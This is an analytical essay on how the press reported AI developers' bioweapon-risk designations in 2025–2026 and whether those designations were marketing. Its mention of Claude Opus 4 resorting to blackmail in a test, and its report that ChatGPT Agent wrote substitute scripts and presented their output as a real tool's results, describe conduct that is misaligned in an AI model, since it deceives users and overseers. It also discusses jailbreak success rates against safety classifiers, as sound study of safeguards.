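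Semafor was more restrained and did not claim that the blackmail had led to the new safeguards. It described the blackmail, mentioned a long-standing worry that advanced AI would manipulate people, and then reported the safeguards. But it did not mention biology, so blackmail was the only danger in the article that could have explained the safeguards.

Two of the most widely read blackmail stories, the BBC's article and Shibu (2025), *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, could not have made this mistake because they did not mention ASL-3 or biological weapons. But readers also could not learn from these articles that the stricter safeguards had a separate cause.

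In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) criticized "fear-mongering headlines" about the blackmail test and asked for more context. But in a passage about scheming, blackmail and deception, she wrote that the model had launched with stricter safety protocols "as a result of its tests", and she never mentioned weapons.

The way Anthropic published its results probably contributed to the confusion. Its 120-page system card included both the tests that its policy required and, for the first time, a detailed assessment of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A reporter on a deadline could see a new safety level and alarming new behaviour in the same document and assume that they were connected.

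### What rewriting removed

The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's new AI bot can deceive, blackmail humans, deemed 'significantly higher risk'* rewrote the Axios article and, like Axios, left out Anthropic's caveat. It also left out Axios's explanation that the ranking was largely about nuclear and biological weapons. It wrote only that the ranking "came after testing revealed a series of concerning behaviors", which left blackmail and deception as the only explanation.

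The rewrite also moved the grade from the body of the article to the headline. It left out Anthropic executives' insistence that the latest model was safe after the company's fixes, but kept Amodei's remark that AI had not reached "that threshold yet".

TIME's caveat disappeared in two steps. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter repeated Kaplan's remark about synthesizing something like COVID, but presented it as being about what "malicious actors" could do with Opus 4. The activist Coffey then quoted the newsletter in *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons*. Perrigo's "might be capable of helping" became "makes it easier" in her headline, and she wrote that a prediction about AI had "quickly become a reality". Kaplan's "might be possible" remained because it was inside the quotation. Coffey did not include his statement, from a different part of the TIME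 article, that Anthropic did not know whether the model was risky.

The summary in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus Raises Bio-Risk Safety Concerns During Evaluation* omits the caveat that Anthropic was not entirely certain, although the copy of Perrigo's article below it does mention this. The summary's first key point is that the model "demonstrated concerning bio-risk capabilities".

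Rewriting did not always have this effect. The American Bazaar combined the grade reported by Axios with Kaplan's quotations from TIME and kept his caveat in full. It told readers that the model was a level three risk and, a few sentences later, that Anthropic did not know whether the model was risky.

### The reports side by side

The table covers fifteen articles that mentioned the safety level or the stricter safeguards.

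| Source | Main subject | First claim about the safeguards | Where the caveat appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | Safeguards | Stricter than for any earlier Anthropic model | Sixth paragraph |
| NBC DFW | Safeguards | Anthropic "activated" ASL-3 | Summary and third paragraph |
| The Decoder, launch report | New models and safeguards | Anthropic is activating ASL-3 | Next sentence and last paragraph |
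| RTTNews | Safeguards | "Highest-tier safety protocol" | Second paragraph |
| Crouse | Safeguards | "Tighter security measures" | Fourth paragraph |
| Nolan | Blackmail | "Stricter safety protocols" | Two paragraphs later |
| Pastor | Blackmail and weapons | Activated "in response" to blackmail | Two paragraphs later |
| The American Bazaar | Troubling behaviour | "Level three risk" | Second paragraph |
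| Axios | Deception and blackmail | "Level 3" on a four-point scale | Nowhere |
| The Post Millennial | Deception and blackmail | "Significantly higher risk" | Nowhere |
| Semafor | Blackmail | Levels "reserved for" riskier systems | Nowhere |
| Fox Business | Blackmail | "Concerning behavior" led to ASL-3 | Nowhere |
| The Decoder, later article | Blackmail | "Safety-critical" after troubling behaviour | Nowhere |
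| Goldman | Openness about misbehaviour | Stricter "as a result of its tests" | Nowhere |
| The Stack | Weapons tests and misbehaviour | Both models at "Level 3" | Nowhere |

Eight of the fifteen articles included the caveat in some form. Nobody appears to have counted the coverage systematically. This sample is illustrative and leans towards articles that show a particular mistake or avoid it, so the share across all coverage could be much higher or lower.

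All five articles in the sample that were mainly about the new models' safeguards gave the caveat, but only three of the ten that were mainly about other things did. Those three got it from people at Anthropic. Nolan got it from a spokesperson, and Pastor and The American Bazaar got it from Kaplan's interview with TIME, so TIME's exclusive helped to spread the caveat as well as the alarm.

This suggests that many of the mistakes came from condensing the explanation. A reporter writing about blackmail had one or two sentences for ASL-3, and "Level 3" or "stricter safeguards" fit more easily than an explanation of what Anthropic had been unable to rule out.

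### The case for the alarmed coverage

There were good reasons to be alarmed. The planning trial had shown a large gain, and Kaplan told Perrigo that the model's performance was "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models. Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, also said on the record that his own modelling suggested the model might help someone make a pandemic agent, and reporters had good reason to put this near the top of their stories.

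The scale of the possible harm can also justify prominent coverage of an unproven risk, and the same reasoning led Anthropic to act without proof. Kaplan contrasted most other things a terrorist could do, which might kill 10 or 100 people, with COVID, which had killed millions.

Perrigo gave another reason for the press to watch closely. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, the company judges its own compliance, and the only outside penalty for breaking the policy is possible damage to its reputation. Press coverage is one of the few things that can cause such damage.

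This is a good defence of Perrigo's article, although he could have said more about the limits of the evidence. Kaplan's "modeling" was an estimate of what the test results might mean in the real world, and nobody had made a pathogen with the model's help. Perrigo reported the gain in the trial but not that every participant's plan contained critical failures. Including both facts would have made the story less frightening but no less important.

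The defence does not cover the mistakes in other articles. A large gain in a planning trial does not make ASL-3 a grade, and Kaplan's remark about a pandemic agent does not support the claim that blackmail led to the safeguards. An outlet could have conveyed as much concern by reporting that Anthropic had seen worrying results and could not tell whether the model was dangerous.

Goldman worried that the backlash would also make other companies less open. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. If companies expect frightening headlines whenever they publish worrying results, they have a reason to publish fewer results. Reporters would then have less evidence to check a safety label against.

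## How was OpenAI's "High" biology rating for ChatGPT Agent reported?

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, a level that existing models, such as the reasoning model o3, had not reached. On 17 July, it released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold. Some reporters explained this, while others wrote as if the model had reached the threshold as predicted.

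### The June warning

OpenAI published a blog post and gave interviews to Axios. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company expected its forthcoming models to "reach a high level of risk". OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model could do without safeguards, whereas risk also depends on how well the safeguards work. The article did include a "Reality check", which explained that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new types of weapon and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was more worried about people replicating threats that experts already knew well.

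Other outlets reported on the interview and got some details wrong. Fortune's summary above *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding ...* (Nolan, 2025) called High the company's "highest risk tier", although Critical is higher. It also referred to people with "no scientific background", but OpenAI's footnote had specified novices with "basic relevant training". Futurism wrote that OpenAI was "bragging" that its models might build "brand-new bioweapons", then a few paragraphs later quoted Heidecke saying that AI could not yet do this. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) was more careful and kept the "may" in its headline.

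### What the tests of ChatGPT Agent found

The July system card contained many biology results, often from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio, the group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, ran its own assessment, which mixed control questions that o3 always got right with hard ones that o3 usually got wrong.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT Agent | Compared with o3 |
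|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of making a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average of 40% | Above the baseline | No better |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty lab protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below both | Better |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two | Also between the two |
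| Virology Capabilities Test, 15 hard and 10 control questions | None given | Passed the control questions, failed the hard ones | Similar |
| Two unpublished SecureBio tests, 10 questions each | None given | No score given | Worse |
| World-Class Biology, 10 questions | None given | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

The model's lead on the protocol questions depended partly on a correction to o3's score. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3, just above the median expert, but lowered the figure after doing more to exclude answers o3 could have looked up. The poor results on SecureBio's two unpublished tests may be misleading, because the product seemed to change during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches.

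The clearest gain was on World-Class Biology, but it was measured on only ten questions. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, an equally good model would get four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required searching the literature, which ChatGPT Agent was built to do. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT Agent was better at finding obscure publications, but weaker evidence that it knew more biology.

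Overall, SecureBio found ChatGPT Agent about as good as o3 on tasks that didn't require combining many sources and better on tasks that did. It considered some of the new abilities particularly useful to a malicious actor. In a task about obtaining a pathogen, the model got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models, but it succeeded only partially. In another task, it could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

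OpenAI also invited seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 and thought it could help users significantly, especially graduate students with laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. The model made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months and cost thousands of dollars.

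### The trial with novices

OpenAI also tested novices directly. After a first round with experienced red-teamers who had no background in biosafety, it had a contractor recruit people trained in scientific or technical fields other than biology. Each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT Agent. The quizzes had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin.

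Participants averaged 44.7% on abrin without the model and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI gave 95% confidence intervals for all four averages. If the groups were independent, those intervals imply that the model changed scores by between −3 and +15 percentage points on abrin, and between −13 and +11 on anthrax.

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the real effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. In a one-sided test, p-values this close to 1 mean that the measured effect was well below 0.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a small one.

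The trial could not show whether the model had High capability, because participants used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards. They might have gained little because the model couldn't help them or because the safeguards stopped it from helping. Anthropic's planning trial had avoided this problem by removing the safeguards. An hour is also short compared with the weeks or months of persistent questioning that OpenAI expected a real attacker to need. OpenAI used the trial as evidence that its protections worked.

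### Why OpenAI still chose High

OpenAI explained that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High and that the new one was an incremental improvement. Improvements that each look minor could together push a model over the threshold, so it was sensible not to wait for a dramatic result. The new rating therefore did not reflect a dramatic change in the model. A month earlier, OpenAI had placed o3 below High, and the new model did no better than o3 on several tests.

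OpenAI may have been right to rate ChatGPT Agent "High" but too relaxed about o3. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argued that developers had said their previous generation of models lacked dangerous biological capabilities but "certainly didn't show that". If so, the July decision corrected earlier overconfidence as much as it responded to a new ability.

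### Fortune's headline and its caveats

Fortune covered the decision the day after the launch in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid ...* (Nolan, 2025), a headline that ended with "dangerous bioweapon development". The headline presented this ability as a fact and attributed the claim to OpenAI, which had said that it lacked definitive evidence of the ability.

The text below the headline was less certain. The summary said the model "could also potentially" help novices, and the first paragraph joked that the product might "just maybe" build a biological weapon. It then reported that OpenAI had classified the product's biorisk capability as "high".

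The second paragraph of Nolan's article began, "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance", and continued with wording close to OpenAI's definition of High. Nolan thus presented a description of models over the threshold as a finding about ChatGPT Agent. She had done the same with Claude Opus 4 in her May article.

In the third paragraph, Nolan quoted a social media post by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "the risk is very real". In the fourth, Barak admitted that the company couldn't say for sure whether the model enabled novices. The fifth paragraph described the rating as a "precautionary approach", and in the sixth Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, repeated that there was no definitive evidence. The article had stated the opposite twice before it gave this caveat three times.

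Nolan may not have written the headline, and Barak's remark gave an editor some support for it. But Barak also said that an "unmitigated" ChatGPT Agent could give advice closer to an expert's, while the headline was about the new product, which had safeguards. The novice trial was the most direct evidence about people using something close to that product, and it had found no large benefit. Nolan did not mention the trial, and neither did Semafor, IBTimes UK or the newsletter Transformer.

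### How other outlets handled the missing evidence

Transformer, which covers AI policy, came closest to a full account. Its article *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quoted the whole sentence about definitive evidence, gave the World-Class Biology scores, and noted that the model performed similarly to o3 on other benchmarks. It quoted the experts' view that the model might compress days of research into minutes, but left out their warning about mistakes that could set an attacker back by months.

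Semafor correctly reported that OpenAI was "treating" the model as High, and said the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". But it left out the first half of OpenAI's sentence, which said the company did not have definitive evidence that the model could do this. Semafor's example of such harm, designing a virus, was also a poor fit because the High rating concerns known threats. Experts who tested the model on designing new ones had not found significant uplift.

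IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* changed the meaning of OpenAI's caveat. OpenAI was unsure whether the model could help someone cause severe biological harm at all, but the article reported no direct evidence that it "has enabled" such harm, which sounds as if nobody had yet used it in an attack. The article also reported that internal tests and external audits had "confirmed" the model's ability to give step-by-step help that could simplify making biological threats. This claim had some basis, because SecureBio had found that the model could combine background knowledge, protocols and practical help in one interaction, but OpenAI did not consider the ability confirmed.

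The article also wrongly reported that Barak "told Fortune" what he had written on social media, and that a "takeover mode" let moderators control what users typed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), this mode lets users control the browser themselves and keeps their inputs private.

Other articles made smaller changes. Live Science's *OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can control your PC to do tasks* reported, without a caveat, that the company had said the model "has" high biological and chemical capabilities. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches a general purpose agent in ChatGPT*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, referred to "biological and chemical weapon domains", although OpenAI's category name does not include the word "weapon". By contrast, The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025) mentioned only "more risks"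 under its headline and led with restaurant bookings and shopping.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative read the decision as a precaution. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran wrote that OpenAI believed there was "a risk that Agent could" help novices, a short phrase that kept the uncertainty. She praised the decision but did not assume that the safeguards would work. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) and how quickly OpenAI could catch someone misusing the model.

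The caveat became easier to leave out as time passed. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's cybersecurity forecast, mentioned the June warning, and added that ChatGPT Agent "did indeed rate 'high'". This made the rating sound like confirmation of the June warning, but OpenAI had issued that warning itself and had chosen the rating as a precaution.

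### Google DeepMind and xAI

Two other developers made comparable statements that August. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) said the company could not "rule out" that the model had reached a critical capability level. At this level, a model could significantly help an attacker with few resources cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon. Google was sure only that the model had reached a lower "alert threshold", meant to give early warning. It added safeguards as a precaution and said it needed to evaluate the model further.

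Google based this mainly on the model's general capabilities and the judgment of 15 experts, eight of them internal. They estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. Outside testers found that its answers still contained inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice. Much like OpenAI's evidence, Google's showed real improvements in some steps and persistent gaps in others.

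xAI took a different approach. It had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August. The company wrote that the model had "expert-level biology capabilities". On the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons, but concluded that the model presented a low risk overall. It cautioned that high scores meant greater capability to help with weapons, "not necessarily increased risk". In explaining its choice of tests, xAI also wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for creating bioweapons, a more alarming claim than OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT Agent.

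Both statements seem to have drawn less coverage than OpenAI's. Nobody appears to have counted the reports, but those on OpenAI's June warning and July decision are easy to find in general and business outlets. Reports on Google's alert are scarce and mostly in the trade press. Stein-Perlman, who follows such documents closely, listed all four companies as saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

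| Developer and date | Where the statement appeared | What the company said | Known promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | Announcement, system card and separate report | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Kaplan's interview with TIME |
| OpenAI, 18 June | Its own blog post | Expected upcoming models to reach High | Interviews with Axios; Heidecke's posts |
| OpenAI, 17 July | Launch post and start of the system card | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Barak's and Gu's posts |
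| Google, 1 August | From the eighth page of a model card | Alert threshold reached; critical level not ruled out | Unclear |
| xAI, 20 August | Model card, weeks after release | Expert-level biology; low overall risk | Unclear |

Prominence is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI gave the July decision its own section in the launch post, titled "Our strongest safety stack yet for biological risk". It had already sought attention for the June warning. Dataconomy (2025) embedded the first of Heidecke's posts, and Axios (2025) led its AI newsletter with the warning. Google's statement was in a technical document, although Google may also have publicized it elsewhere.

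The wording probably mattered too. A reporter can put "High" in a headline without explaining it, but "early alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1" takes several sentences to explain. The Decoder tried to simplify it in *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* but swapped the two thresholds, reporting that the model had "crossed a critical threshold" in some areas and "may have reached" the alert threshold. Google had said that the model had reached the alert threshold and might have reached the critical level. Almost a year later, Google DeepMind's Helen King said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company had still not reached a critical level.

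Reporters already had a different story about xAI. Fortune (2025) had covered the missing safety report in July, and Transformer reported that Grok 4 had given testers detailed instructions for making nerve agents. When the model card finally appeared, it contained no new rating, and its overall conclusion was reassuring.

These explanations are inferences from the timing, placement and wording of the statements, not from anything reporters said about their choices. Other differences could matter as much. ChatGPT was a household name, while Google offered Deep Think only to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. The news was also less novel by August because two other companies had already made similar announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose statements drew more attention, both announced early and made staff available to discuss the statements, so four companies are too few to show which of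 these differences mattered most.

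## Were the designations marketing?

Critics who call the designations marketing can mean different things. Some think the developer does not believe its own warning. Others accept that it does, but think it publicises the warning to win customers, investors or favourable laws. A critic could also leave motives aside and claim only that the warning works as advertising, because a model that might help someone make a weapon sounds more powerful than one that could not.

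Each claim needs its own evidence. Internal messages in which staff dismissed the risk, or filters that blocked very little, would support a charge of insincerity. To show that a company exploited a warning it believed, a critic could look at how it timed the announcement, which reporters it briefed, and whether its lobbyists cited the designation. The claim about advertising concerns the audience, so testing it would require sales figures or experiments comparing people who have seen a warning with people who have not.

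### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

In one prominent accusation, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or a company within it, bends regulation to its own benefit. On this theory, frightened legislators pass rules that only large developers can afford to follow.

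Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark wrote in the essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Sacks's post was not about ASL-3, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 almost five months earlier. His charge would also apply to the designation if Anthropic had used it to win support for state laws, but he did not make that connection in the post.

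Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei rebutted the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, while LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman defended the company. Being on good terms with the administration does little to answer a charge of profiting from fear.

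California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would therefore do little to hold back startups, although a large developer might still prefer it to a stricter law. Sacks's charge could be true even if Anthropic were sincere, because a company can fear a technology and want rules that suit its business.

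### Critics of the designations themselves

The Stack, which thought the risks of Opus 4 were low, raised the possible "marketing utility" of the warnings about it. It pointed out that Anthropic had "over 1,700 models to compete with now". A developer in such a crowded market needs to stand out, and a warning about bioweapons attracts attention.

Although a prominent warning about a low risk looks suspicious, The Stack took its reassuring evidence from Anthropic's own system card, including the errors that would have stopped many attackers. A company that wanted to advertise a frighteningly capable model would have had good reason to omit those errors. The mixed results also fit a precautionary decision.

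OpenAI faced a similar accusation in June 2025, when Futurism described its forecast about future models as "bragging". OpenAI then published the trial in which ChatGPT Agent gave novices no large benefit. Even if that result is evidence that the safeguards worked, it would be odd for a company to publish it while trying to promote its product's dangerous abilities.

Researchers who studied the designations in detail had other complaints. Ho and Berg found the evidence weak but the Opus 4 decision largely justified. Such researchers might have been expected to notice if the companies had been exaggerating the danger, but Stein-Perlman thought developers had been too relaxed about the models they had not designated, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. He does worry about AI risk, so he may be quicker to spot too little caution than too much.

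Other writers apply the phrase "fear marketing" to Anthropic's warnings in general. The trade journal DRJ argued that attackers backed by China or Russia run their own models on their own hardware and do not care "whether Claude ships with ASL-2 or ASL-3 controls". That may be a fair point about hacking, the subject of DRJ's article and of the 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. But it does not apply to the biological designation, which concerned people with basic scientific training and no state backing. Such people have no private model, although they might find another company's model with weaker filters.

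### The precedent of GPT-2

Suspicion of this kind goes back at least to 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, but released only a small version of it. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

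News outlets ran headlines calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Amodei and Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, before co-founding Anthropic, so critics who remember GPT-2 have a reason to be wary of their later warnings.

The GPT-2 episode shows that a warning can draw a lot of attention to a model and that the feared harm may not occur. It does not show that OpenAI made up its concern, since people can sincerely fear things that do not happen. OpenAI was also not selling GPT-2, so holding it back cost little revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, put Opus 4 on sale the day it announced ASL-3, so its safeguards risked annoying paying customers.

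### What the safeguards cost

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" and warned that they might occasionally affect legitimate queries. It gave no figure for Opus 4, but its researchers had already measured both effects in the first generation of these classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation increased compute use by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, or about one in 260. It also cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

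Anthropic researchers conceded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that costs on this scale had "limited the deployment viability" of the original system. The version on Opus 4 was probably cheaper. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company used smaller classifiers in production than in its large public test and aimed for fewer false alarms.

Specialists were wrongly blocked much more often than the average suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry exam but 26% of graduate-level ones. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to block newly discovered attacks, false alarms on a set of hard biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These figures come from laboratory tests, not from Opus 4's users. Opus 4's classifiers at first covered only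 biological weapons, so they affected chemists less than biologists.

This pattern fits poorly with the marketing theory. A biologist who hears that a model is alarmingly good at biology may want to buy it, but is among the people it is most likely to refuse. Anthropic let organisations apply for exemptions only if it had an established relationship with them, and it checked their legitimacy and security before granting one.

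Anthropic also kept accepting the drawbacks of its safeguards after the headlines had faded. It applied ASL-3 protections to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told developers in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* that the filters might block legitimate requests. Its researchers meanwhile made the safeguards much less burdensome. The next generation of classifiers added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

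The safeguards cost Anthropic still more business in 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update reduced these diversions by about 85%, but the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. By then Anthropic's assessments had found that the model could provide significant uplift, so the restrictions were no longer a precaution against an unproven danger, but they do show how much business the company would turn away once it was convinced of the danger.

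### The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic held back a model over biological risk before it had an ASL-3 launch to publicise. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, recounts the story from a TIME investigation. In February 2025, five members of the company's frontier red team, which studies how Claude could be misused, learned that a controlled trial had indicated that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours going through the results but still could not tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release for ten days.

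The trial may have been an early round of the planning trial that Anthropic later ran on Opus 4. If so, the alarm was partly about an early uplift figure, and the model's reported uplift was much lower by the time Opus 4 came out.

The story is evidence that the staff's concern was sincere, because they were reacting to a result in private. The outcome is also hard to explain as publicity. Anthropic could have used the result in February to advertise a dangerous model, but it concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sufficiently far below the capability threshold and released it under the existing ASL-2 standard.

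Anthropic may have shown that restraint for commercial reasons. It decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model only after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, so the protections were not ready for that launch. Under Anthropic's own policy, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the stricter designation would have meant a much longer wait before release. Anthropic therefore had a reason to find the model safe enough, and it first used the ASL-3 label when doing so would no longer delay a release.

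The account also depends on people at Anthropic, including Logan Graham, who leads the red team and recalled "a fun and interesting day". Their memories may be accurate, but the story makes the company look good. The release was also delayed by only ten days, so most customers who wanted the model in mid-February could still buy it at the end of the month.

### How much do the costs prove?

Economists treat a costly action as good evidence of belief when someone without the belief would not have taken it. Let *p* again be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, *L* the loss they would prevent if it has, and *A* the commercial value of the publicity. A developer that takes the danger seriously will pay for safeguards when *p* × *L* + *A* exceeds *C*, while one that privately thinks *p* is close to zero will pay only when *A* alone exceeds *C*.

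The cost of the safeguards rules out insincerity only if it exceeded the value of the publicity, and Anthropic has not published either amount for Opus 4. Cheaper safeguards are also weaker evidence of sincerity. A company might well spend 1% more on computing to get publicity, but a 23.7% increase is harder to explain that way.

A cynical developer, however, could make the same announcement with much weaker filters, provided nobody found out, because the publicity comes from the announcement and most of the expense comes from making the filters work. Anthropic made discovery more likely by offering outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for each universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on many questions. In an earlier public test with chemical weapons questions, 339 people got past the classifiers once, but only four did so on all eight questions, taking about 50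 hours each on average. Those classifiers were a real barrier, although the ones on Opus 4 were different.

Some of the other safeguards are weaker evidence of what Anthropic believed. ASL-3 required it to protect the model's weights from theft, for instance by making two people approve access to them. But the weights are among the company's most valuable property, and it would want to protect them from competitors and criminals even without any risk from biological weapons. Anthropic also reported that limiting the flow of data out of its systems had helped it detect and respond to other problems. The classifiers are stronger evidence because they have no such side benefit and turn customers away.

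Anthropic also limited the scope of its safeguards. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was not trying to stop every possible misuse and that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic. Perrigo explained that broader restrictions would have made Claude less useful than its rivals. In its safeguards report, Anthropic rejected a stricter interpretation of its standard partly because it would bring "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". The company expected that an effective public jailbreak might be available on as many as 10 to 20% of days.

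Most importantly, Anthropic still released Opus 4. An expensive safeguard can cost less than the alternatives, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic explained that a very broad biology filter let it release that model while it worked on a narrower filter, and that waiting would have taken weeks or months. The cost of ASL-3 for Opus 4 should likewise be compared with the costs of the alternatives. Holding the model back would have lost Anthropic sales, and releasing it under ASL-2 would have meant defending a decision that its test results supported only weakly. Some of Anthropic's spending on ASL-3 protected it from that criticism.

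### Lovely's report and Anthropic's answer

The company also wrote the rules that imposed these burdens, and it could change them. On the day Opus 4 launched, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in his newsletter Obsolete that Anthropic had dropped one of its earliest safety commitments. In September 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which would have kept it from releasing a model at one level before defining the next. When Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, the policy contained no full definition of ASL-4.

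An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. After he published the article, Anthropic added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level, and that these were still missing. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but had not clearly flagged it in its main list of revisions. A comment under the article noted that Anthropic had replaced the promise with a commitment to revisit its thresholds once it reached a new level.

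Lovely then asked what a commitment was worth if a company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Lovely was not much reassured, because the Trust seemed behind schedule in appointing directors. He disclosed that he had received funding from the Omidyar Network, which has invested in Anthropic.

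A second change took effect eight days before the launch. The policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic considered this change minor and argued that theft of the weights was not a large part of the risk from amateurs. The timing still looks bad because the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

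Lovely asked whether voluntary commitments can bind a company under competitive pressure, and his evidence on that question is strong. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic did not believe its warning. The promise to define ASL-4 concerned models more dangerous than Opus 4, and dropping it removed none of Opus 4's protections. The change to the security standard did make ASL-3 easier to meet, but a company that was worried about bioweapons and short of time might have made the same change.

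Later events raise similar doubts about Anthropic's reliability, but they don't show what its leaders believed in May 2025. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* described how the company removed its commitment to pause development from the policy in February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had disclosed a large gap in its safeguards.

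The charge that Anthropic did not believe its warning is poorly supported. The company turned away some of its customers, kept doing so with later models, and delayed a release because of a result it had not announced. There is less such evidence for OpenAI. The best argument for its sincerity is that it published results that weakened its own warning. Neither company has shown that it would cancel a launch.

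### Did the companies seek to gain from the warnings?

Both companies wanted people to hear about their designations. Lovely noticed that TIME published its exclusive about Opus 4 too early, took it down, and put it back at about 9:45 a.m. Pacific time, just as the new models became available. This suggests that Anthropic and TIME had agreed to publish the article at launch. OpenAI briefed Axios on its June forecast and featured its biological safeguards prominently in the launch post for ChatGPT Agent.

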